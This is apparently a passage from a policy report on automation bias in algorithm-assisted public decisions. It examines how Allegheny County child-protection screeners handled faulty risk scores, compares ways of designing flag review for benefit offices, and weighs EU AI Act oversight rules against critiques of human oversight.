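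None of these studies tested what workers do when a software error makes the score wrong. A team that follows only accurate scores can look the same as one that follows every score until the tool produces a wrong one, as it did in Allegheny County.

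## Could Allegheny County's call screeners tell when the score was wrong?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score in child-protection screening since August 2016. For at least the first 16 months, a software fault made many of the scores wrong. The call screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the facts the software had lost. Their decisions from those months are the best available record of how officials treat wrong scores on live cases. As in Colorado, the screeners were deciding whether to send an investigator to a family, not whether to pay a benefit.

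### The score, the flag and the supervisor

The original tool combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the family in. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the family out. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example in which an older child scores 12 and 15, a younger one scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees a 15.

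If any child scored 18 or more on the foster-care model, the tool also flagged the family as a "mandatory" screen-in. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a supervisor could override this default and screen the family out, but had to document the reasons. A family could score 20 without being flagged if the 20 came from the model that predicted new reports.

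Supervisors reviewed every screener's recommendation before the tool existed, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), so the approval rule added only a default and some paperwork for flagged families.

Staff overrode the default fairly often. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors screened out 21% of flagged children, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report 34% of flagged cases. The 21% figure is apparently based on corrected scores rather than the flags that staff saw. Both rates are far higher than the Polish caseworkers' rate of one change in a hundred.

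### What the fault did

The main problem was that live database queries returned zeros instead of real values, which often made a family's history look shorter than it was. Cheng and colleagues date the county's fix to December 2017, but Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date it to February 2019.

In a later version of their paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores staff saw on 10,946 referrals with scores recalculated from corrected data. The displayed score was too low in 53% of cases, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, though most errors were small. The fault affected some flags much more than others.

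| | Corrected score called for a flag | Corrected score did not |
|---|---|---|
| Flag shown | 891 | 41 |
| No flag shown | 1,958 | 8,056 |

The software left out more than two-thirds of the flags it should have shown, but added only 41 that it shouldn't have. So the fault provides plenty of evidence about omission errors but very little about commission errors, which an innocent benefit applicant has most reason to fear.

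A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have calculated with the right data. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the child. All 135 wrong flags in Leila's office were of this second kind, because the tool was working as designed, so we can't infer from the Allegheny fault how well reviewers would spot them.

### What screeners did with the bad scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues first had to establish that screeners used the tool, because people who ignore a score can't be misled by its errors. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45% after the launch, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose corrected score called for a flag and fell among cases with low and moderate scores. The later version of the paper gives different levels but the same pattern, with a rise from 65% to 77% for cases that called for a flag and a fall from 61%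 to 49% for the others.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the tool could have caused the change. The researchers checked for an existing trend by comparing 2015 with the first half of 2016, both before the launch, and found similar decisions in the two periods.

They then compared families with the same displayed score but different corrected scores. A screener who followed only the displayed score would have treated these families alike. The table shows the results for displayed scores between 11 and 15.

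| Displayed score of 11–15 | Screened in | Accepted for services, if screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | About 15% |

"Accepted for services" means that the county opened a case after investigating. The investigators worked in different offices from the screeners and never saw the score, so their decisions are a more independent check than the one in Amsterdam, where staff judged flags they knew about. By this measure, screeners were right to refer many of the families whose scores were too low. However, the check covers only the families that screeners referred, so nobody knows how many of those they screened out also needed help.

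Other results support this conclusion. Screeners sent investigators to about 30% of families with the lowest displayed scores. Among families who should have had a flag, they screened in about the same share whether or not the flag appeared, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. After the launch, the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that staff linked to an existing open case rose from 19% to 23%.

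Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they treated these families much like families whose displayed scores were correct. They screened in 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of wrongly flagged ones. The difference could mean that they recognized some of the wrong flags, but it could easily be chance, because the 57% rate is based on about 41 cases and has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points.

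### Did they notice the errors, or just read the file?

Screeners could have made these decisions without noticing an error. The county's records still showed the family's correct history, and a screener who had read of five earlier reports would worry about the family whatever the score. A screener who ignored the score entirely would also pass this test. The results show that screeners did not blindly follow the score, but they don't show that anyone recognised it was faulty, and Cheng and Chouldechova report that the screeners were unaware of the problem.

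The results also don't show that the bad scores had no influence. The fault lowered scores mainly for families with more recorded history. In the later version of the paper, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families whose displayed score was too low as for families with the same corrected score and a correct display. A lower score is very unlikely to have made screeners more worried. The likelier explanation, which the researchers also give, is that these families were at greater risk than even their corrected scores indicated. Once screened in, they had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

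This extra risk helps to justify the screeners' decisions, but it could also hide the effect of a low score. Suppose that two groups of families should both have a flag, and the software shows it for only one of them. (The figures are invented.)

| | Screened in if staff see no score | Screened in with the display staff saw |
|---|---|---|
| Flag shown correctly | 65% | 75% |
| Flag missing, score too low | 85% | 75% |

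The low score prevented 10 investigations in every 100 families, and the flag caused 10 in the other group. A researcher who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the missing flag made no difference.

The size of the errors also limits the test. Among cases that should have had a flag, only about 10% had scores off by more than five points. A family whose corrected score is 19 will still look risky if the screener sees a 16. Small errors in the middle of the scale may be an even weaker test, since Eiermann and colleagues found that the Colorado teams disregarded mid-range scores.

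### A slight bias when the flag was wrong

The later version of the paper qualifies the original result. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a wrong flag, together with the inflated score behind it, was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation, after controlling for the month, the call screener and the type of allegation. For a family with a 50% chance of being investigated otherwise, that corresponds to a 71% chance. They call the result non-significant because its p-value of 0.02 was above the threshold of 0.01 they had set, but it would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05.

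Wrongly flagged families whom staff screened in were also less likely than similar families to receive services or have an old case reopened. Automation bias would produce this pattern of more investigations that find less. The researchers call it a "slight tendency", and 41 cases are too few to support a stronger claim.

The problem seems to have come with the flag, because a score that was too high had much less effect by itself. It multiplied the odds of an investigation by only about 1.2, and investigators were no less likely to find that those families needed services.

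The word "mandatory" may have convinced staff that the family was in more danger than the file suggested. Or staff may have doubted the flag but followed it because disagreeing took more work. According to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), interviews by Kawakami and colleagues found that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Those interviews, and the weak effect of a high score without a flag, make the second explanation somewhat better. But a flag is a blunter warning than a score, so staff may have found it more convincing.

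It is unclear whose decision the flag changed, because accounts differ on when screeners saw the score. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners who assessed the danger and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. If that was the usual order, the flag could have influenced only the supervisor, who also had to document an override. Cheng and Chouldechova instead describe screeners who made a recommendation after seeing the score.

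The county could have distinguished between the two explanations by asking staff to rate the danger to the child again after the flag appeared. Their rating would rise if they believed a wrong flag, but stay the same if they changed their decision only to avoid paperwork. An investigator visits the family either way, but the difference matters for choosing a remedy.

### Did experience protect screeners?

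Many of the screeners had done the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this experience taught them to interpret a family's records for themselves. If so, the office might become worse at catching wrong scores as those screeners leave.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied the decisions of 76 screeners. Eleven were senior staff who had worked both before and after the tool's launch, 16 had started after it, and 49 were temporary or occasional. The newer staff's decisions followed the displayed score more closely than the senior staff's. Senior staff screened in more families at every score, even after the researchers controlled for the supervisor, the type of allegation and other features of the case.

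The newer screeners may have deferred to the score, or the senior ones may have given it too little weight, and Cheng and Chouldechova had no measure of which group made better decisions. If the newer staff had deferred blindly, they should also have been worse at compensating for the faulty scores. The researchers found no evidence of that, but with 11 people in one group and 16 in the other, they could have missed a real difference. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, and the scores might not reflect that complexity.

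### Overrides and race

Cheng and colleagues considered what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and screened in every child with a corrected score of 15 or more. This rule would have produced about as many investigations as the real decisions did.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
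| The score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff disagreed with the hypothetical rule for more than a third of the children. They screened out 22% of all Black children and 18% of white children against the rule, and screened in 13% of Black children and about 19% of white children against it. These disagreements cut the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children by more than half. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to staff considering the whole case and allowing for the tool's limitations.

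The smaller gap is weak evidence that staff recognised the tool's mistakes, however, because random disagreement would have narrowed it too. If staff had reversed the rule's decision for a random 36% of children, which is about how often they disagreed with it, the gap would have been

20 × (1 − 2 × 0.36) ≈ 6 points

That is smaller than the gap they actually left. Crediting their judgment would require knowing whether they treated the right families differently. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than staff did, and argue that staff were pursuing a different goal, such as keeping children safe in the short term. Some of the disagreements may also result from the fault, since the researchers used corrected scores that staff had not always seen.

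Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff decisions with and without the tool. Before the tool launched, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After the launch, that gap narrowed by 3.3 points overall. The gap among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, most of which were now screened in by default, narrowed by 6 points, or about 65%. The default may have narrowed the gap by leaving staff less room to treat similar families differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues had noticed that screen-in rates for cases that warranted a flag rose slightly more among white children than among Black children.

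A rule that discourages overrides can make staff more consistent, but it may also lead them to follow more of the tool's false alarms. An office that measured only fairness between groups would see the improvement but not the extra errors.

The evidence on race is not settled. In the later version of their paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in the racial gap after the tool's launch, but their data stopped at the end of 2017. Rittenhouse and colleagues followed referrals until the autumn of 2019. Two of the three researchers who wrote the Rittenhouse paper also built the tool under contract to the county.

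### The tool has changed since

These results describe the first version of the tool, which the county replaced in November 2018. The newer version no longer predicts whether someone will report the family again, because a high score for that prediction could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. It also dropped public-assistance records and added birth records, according to Cheng and colleagues.

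Under the rules that the county described in 2024, staff see a "high-risk protocol" flag instead of a number if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16. The software then preselects the option to screen the call in. Supervisors can still change this, and the county says they regularly do.

It is unclear whether staff now follow too many high-risk flags. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that, after the new model and related policy changes, staff screened in substantially more of the children under the high-risk protocol. The chance that a screened-in child's family would be accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Needless investigations could explain that fall, but the rate also fell among families the county was legally required to investigate, so the policy changes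 may explain at least part of it.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on an undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the tool is still in use, and describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The county's 2024 review describes it as the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home. Removal is a narrower outcome than harm and depends partly on what officials do.

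The newer rules also attach a recommendation to low scores. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, staff see "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects screening out. Screeners don't need a supervisor's special approval to screen the family in anyway, so this recommendation is easier to override than the one for high scores. But low scores came with no recommendation in 2016 and 2017, when screeners investigated so many families with falsely low scores. Nobody has published a similar test of what screeners do when the software preselects screening out because of a falsely low score.

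## What makes reviewers judge flagged cases more independently?

Allegheny County made it easier to follow a high score than to depart from one. A benefit office can arrange the work differently by changing when reviewers see the flag, what information it includes, what they have to write down and how much time they get. Each change addresses only some of the ways a flag affects decisions.

### Judging the file before the flag appears

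An office can ask reviewers to read the file and record a provisional decision before the software shows the flag. They will then have read the landlord's letter before they learn that Leila was flagged as high-risk, so the score can't be their starting point. A reviewer who weighs the evidence correctly will reach the same estimate in either order. The letter lowers the odds of an error from 1:9 to 1:72, and the flag then raises them to 4:72, a probability of about 5%.

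Showing the flag only after reviewers have looked at the case does less to prevent double counting. A reviewer who is already worried about a large payment may take the flag as independent confirmation, although the payment triggered it. The delay also does little to reduce the risk of blame, which is just as high for disagreeing with a late flag as with an early one.

The child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, made their decisions before seeing the risk score, and seeing it changed only two of 207 decisions. No team there saw the score first, so the order may not be why so few decisions changed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists also judged every image without AI help first, and wrong AI estimates still swayed some of them. But they saw those estimates at least two weeks later and may have forgotten their first answers, which is less likely when a reviewer has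 just written an answer down.

Spending three extra minutes on each of the 195 flagged files would take Leila's office just under ten hours, or $390 at the $40 hourly labour cost that *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses for US food-benefit reviewers. A reviewer who has committed to a view in writing may also cling to it when the flag is right.

### Hiding flagged files among ordinary ones

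A first decision is independent only if the reviewer doesn't know the case was flagged, and reviewers on a team that receives only flagged files always know. DWP, the UK benefits department, avoids this problem by mixing high-risk requests with control requests. Reviewers who never see a score can't anchor on it or be blamed for dismissing it, although the queue itself may still make them suspicious.

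How well unflagged files hide which cases were flagged depends on how many are mixed in. The table shows what would happen if Leila's office added randomly chosen unflagged files to its 195 flagged ones.

| Unflagged files added | Share of the queue with an error | Errors among the added files | Sound applications among the added files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 26% | 2 | 47 |
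| 195 | 18% | 10 | 185 |

Adding a few unflagged files to the queue barely changes what a reviewer should think about any file in it. Adding as many unflagged files as flagged ones changes it a lot, but 185 more people with sound applications then face a check. At 12 minutes a file, reading the 195 extra files would take 39 hours and cost $1,560, but it would let the office estimate how many errors the tool misses.

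DWP's published count of rejections covers only the high-risk requests, so it can't show whether mixing the queue changed anyone's decisions.

### Naming the discrepancy instead of scoring the case

A flag could also show the reviewer what looks wrong. Leila's flag might read "large payment not declared as income", and Tomas's "payslips name an employer missing from the form". Leila's reviewer could then see that the flag and the bank statement refer to the same payment, and would be less likely to count it twice. The reviewer would have no score to anchor on and would know which document to look for.

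*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a simulation from November 2026, compares risk scores with this approach, in which a language model reads each file and marks specific discrepancies. Many states already use predictive models to pick cases for a second check before payment. Under a 2025 US law, states will have to pay part of their food-benefit costs from October 2027 if at least 6% of the money goes out in the wrong amounts.

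The study simulated a language model's flags instead of having a model read case files. The simulation starts with errors that auditors had found in real cases, flags 80% of those a language model could detect, and adds false flags until one flag in five is wrong. It covers 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above the 6% line.

| | Ordinary check, guided by a risk score | Check of a specific flag |
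|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes for each part of the file | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Jurisdictions brought below 6% | 25 of 27 | 19 of 27 |

Specific flags alone help fewer jurisdictions because they can't reveal a job that leaves no trace in the file. Using both methods works best, bringing 26 jurisdictions below the line. Reviewers first check the flags, starting with the highest-risk cases, and then search the unflagged files in order of risk. Where risk scores alone also succeed, they typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

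The 80% correction rate for reviewers is assumed rather than measured, and much of the cost advantage depends on similar assumptions. A reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour, of which 80% are real, and corrects 80% of those will fix about 7.7 errors. The same reviewer can make six ordinary checks an hour and will fix at most three errors, even if every part of every file contains one. If ordinary checks also succeed 80% of the time, the cost ratio falls from about 7 to 2.8. If the only change is that ordinary checks take five minutes instead of ten, the ratio falls to 3.5. Even five minutes may be too long, because experienced staff in one state took less time than that to check earned and unearned income together, which the simulation counts as two checks.

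Changing the assumed correction rate for flagged errors also changes how many jurisdictions get below the line.

| Flagged errors that reviewers correct | Specific flags alone | Flags and risk scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The simulation leaves out the kind of automation bias that would hurt Leila, in which a reviewer accepts a false flag. It assumes that reviewers always dismiss false flags, so each one only wastes five minutes of their time, but real reviewers might accept some. Precise advice can also mislead people, as the chatbot's wrong suggestions did in the Los Angeles experiment. The study doesn't measure delays, wrongful refusals or needless requests for documents, and it recommends that real pilots measure them.

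### Suggested questions for unemployment claims

The tool that Magesh and colleagues built to draft questions for Colorado's unemployment-benefit adjudicators also points to particular issues instead of rating the whole case. One language model lists topics, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from these topics or adds others, and a second model drafts questions on them. The researchers trained both models on questions written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

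The trial used 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs and assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The researchers measured drafting time, the number of questions, the edits and the quality of the questionnaires, but not whether the tool changed who got benefits.

Adjudicators asked for more information on 87% of claims with or without the tool, so its suggestions made questionnaires longer but not more frequent. This is mildly encouraging for an office worried that naming an issue will make staff suspicious of everyone. But a suggested topic is a weaker prompt than a high-risk flag, and the trial had no group that saw a risk score instead.

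Two of the adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred their questionnaires with the tool to those without. Their work without the tool had compared poorly with their colleagues'. The tool may therefore help weaker adjudicators most, but the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their own survey answers.

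### Giving reasons for agreement too

In Allegheny County, disagreeing with a flag meant extra paperwork. An office can remove that imbalance by requiring a written reason whether the reviewer follows the flag or overrides it. The reason should cite a fact in the file, because reviewers could otherwise justify every agreement by writing "high-risk case". Leila's reviewer would then have to explain the large payment and would be more likely to find the letter about the deposit.

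Writing a reason would again cost Leila's office about $390, at three minutes a file. Reviewers under pressure might paste in the same sentence each time, and they would still fear an audit that looks only for wrong approvals. To address that fear, the office would have to audit refusals too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the things that seem to affect automation bias, but that finding isn't specific to written reasons.

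### Practising on wrong flags

Training can include closed files that the tool is known to have gotten wrong. Reviewers who miss the landlord's letter in a practice file learn that skipping it can lead to a wrong decision. Practice might also help them judge how accurate the tool is, which the Los Angeles caseworkers could not do with their chatbot.

A course made up entirely of wrong flags could teach reviewers to ignore all flags, a form of algorithm aversion. In Leila's office, a realistic set of 20 flagged files would contain about 14 wrong flags and six right ones. Reviewers would also need practice with unflagged files like Tomas's, or they would learn to question the tool only when it flags a file.

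Amsterdam's training and instructions for staff provide no evidence either way, because the city had no comparison group.

### More time for each file

Time pressure can make reviewers skip documents, and training doesn't give them more time to read. Doubling the time for each flagged file from 12 minutes to 24 would take Leila's office another 39 hours and cost $1,560. The extra time would make it easier to clear Leila, but it would also uncover more small faults in flagged files than in unflagged ones. Doubling the time for the 805 unflagged files too would avoid this imbalance and give reviewers a better chance of noticing Tomas's second employer. That would take another 161 hours and cost $6,440.

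Some evidence suggests that reviewers judge more independently when they have more time. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists gave the AI's estimates somewhat more weight under a ten-second countdown. The Colorado adjudicators did better work than usual when they had no backlog, though extra time is only one possible reason. One of them thought the tool would be most useful during a backlog, which is also when adjudicators would have the least time to correct it.

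### What the EU's AI Act requires

Annex III, point 5(a), of the EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. "High-risk" here describes the system, not the flag on an applicant's file.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), under the European Commission's draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on the classification, so a tool stays in this category even if a person makes the decision. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, but not those that profile people. A score based on an applicant's income, housing and earlier benefits would probably count as profiling.

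Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. For systems that identify people from their biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to verify each match separately, but it has no such rule for benefit decisions.

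These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to move the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were running late. A tool already in use by then falls under the rules only once its design changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that started using a tool in November 2027 and did not change its design significantly could have more than two and a half years before the duties applied. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must already support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

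The European Commission's guidance is also unfinished. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. Separate guidelines will cover what providers and users must do. The Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

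Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the awareness duty falls on the provider, while some causes of automation bias lie with the organisation that uses the tool. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the benefit office decides how many files each reviewer gets and whether an override needs a supervisor's signature. The Act requires the office to choose competent overseers, but not to give them a caseload that leaves time to disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of mandating awareness of it.

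### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, a US researcher who studies government algorithms, doubts that rules like these protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviews 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight they require. As a result, he argues, the policies do harm by making flawed tools look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the results to frontline staff.

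If reviewers in Leila's office spot 60% of wrong flags and refuse everyone else who is flagged, 54 of the 135 applicants wrongly flagged by the present tool lose their benefit. With a tool that wrongly flags twice as many people, 108 do. The office could truthfully say of either tool that a human makes every decision, but applicants couldn't learn about this difference from that statement.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the tool at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

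Child-protection evidence from Allegheny County and Colorado indicates that people sometimes oversee tools better than Green suggests. But those workers had information that their tools lacked, and benefit reviewers often have less of this information.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they would spread it over several levels. A reviewer might correct one flag, while specialists watch for patterns across thousands of cases and can retrain or redesign the tool. In Leila's office, where 135 flags are wrong, only the specialists could reduce that number. Gaube, Langer and colleagues are therefore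 close to Green's view that the institution has to answer for the tool.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how an inspector could tell whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that staff have had training and that the software has a stop button. It is cheap, but an office could pass even if its reviewers accept every flag. An inspector could instead run an experiment to see whether reviewers catch and correct wrong outputs. Experiments take expertise and money, their results may not carry over to another office, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

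In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, argues more pessimistically that a regulator can see whether an office assigned and trained someone but can't verify that the person can really override the tool.

An office could measure that ability at least partly by testing reviewers on closed files. It could take 164 applications that later proved sound, put a false flag on a random half and compare how often reviewers approve each half. That sample is large enough to detect a fall in approvals from 80% to 60%. At 12 minutes a file, the test would take about 33 hours of reviewers' time and cost roughly $1,300, plus the cost of design and analysis. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so a good result would be less conclusive than a bad one.

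Green's demand for evidence is compatible with all of this, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what a good result would permit. If reviewers catch most wrong flags, that shows the human check works, but not that the office should be scoring applicants or has a right to use the facts it relies on. Green would leave those questions to public review before any files are flagged.
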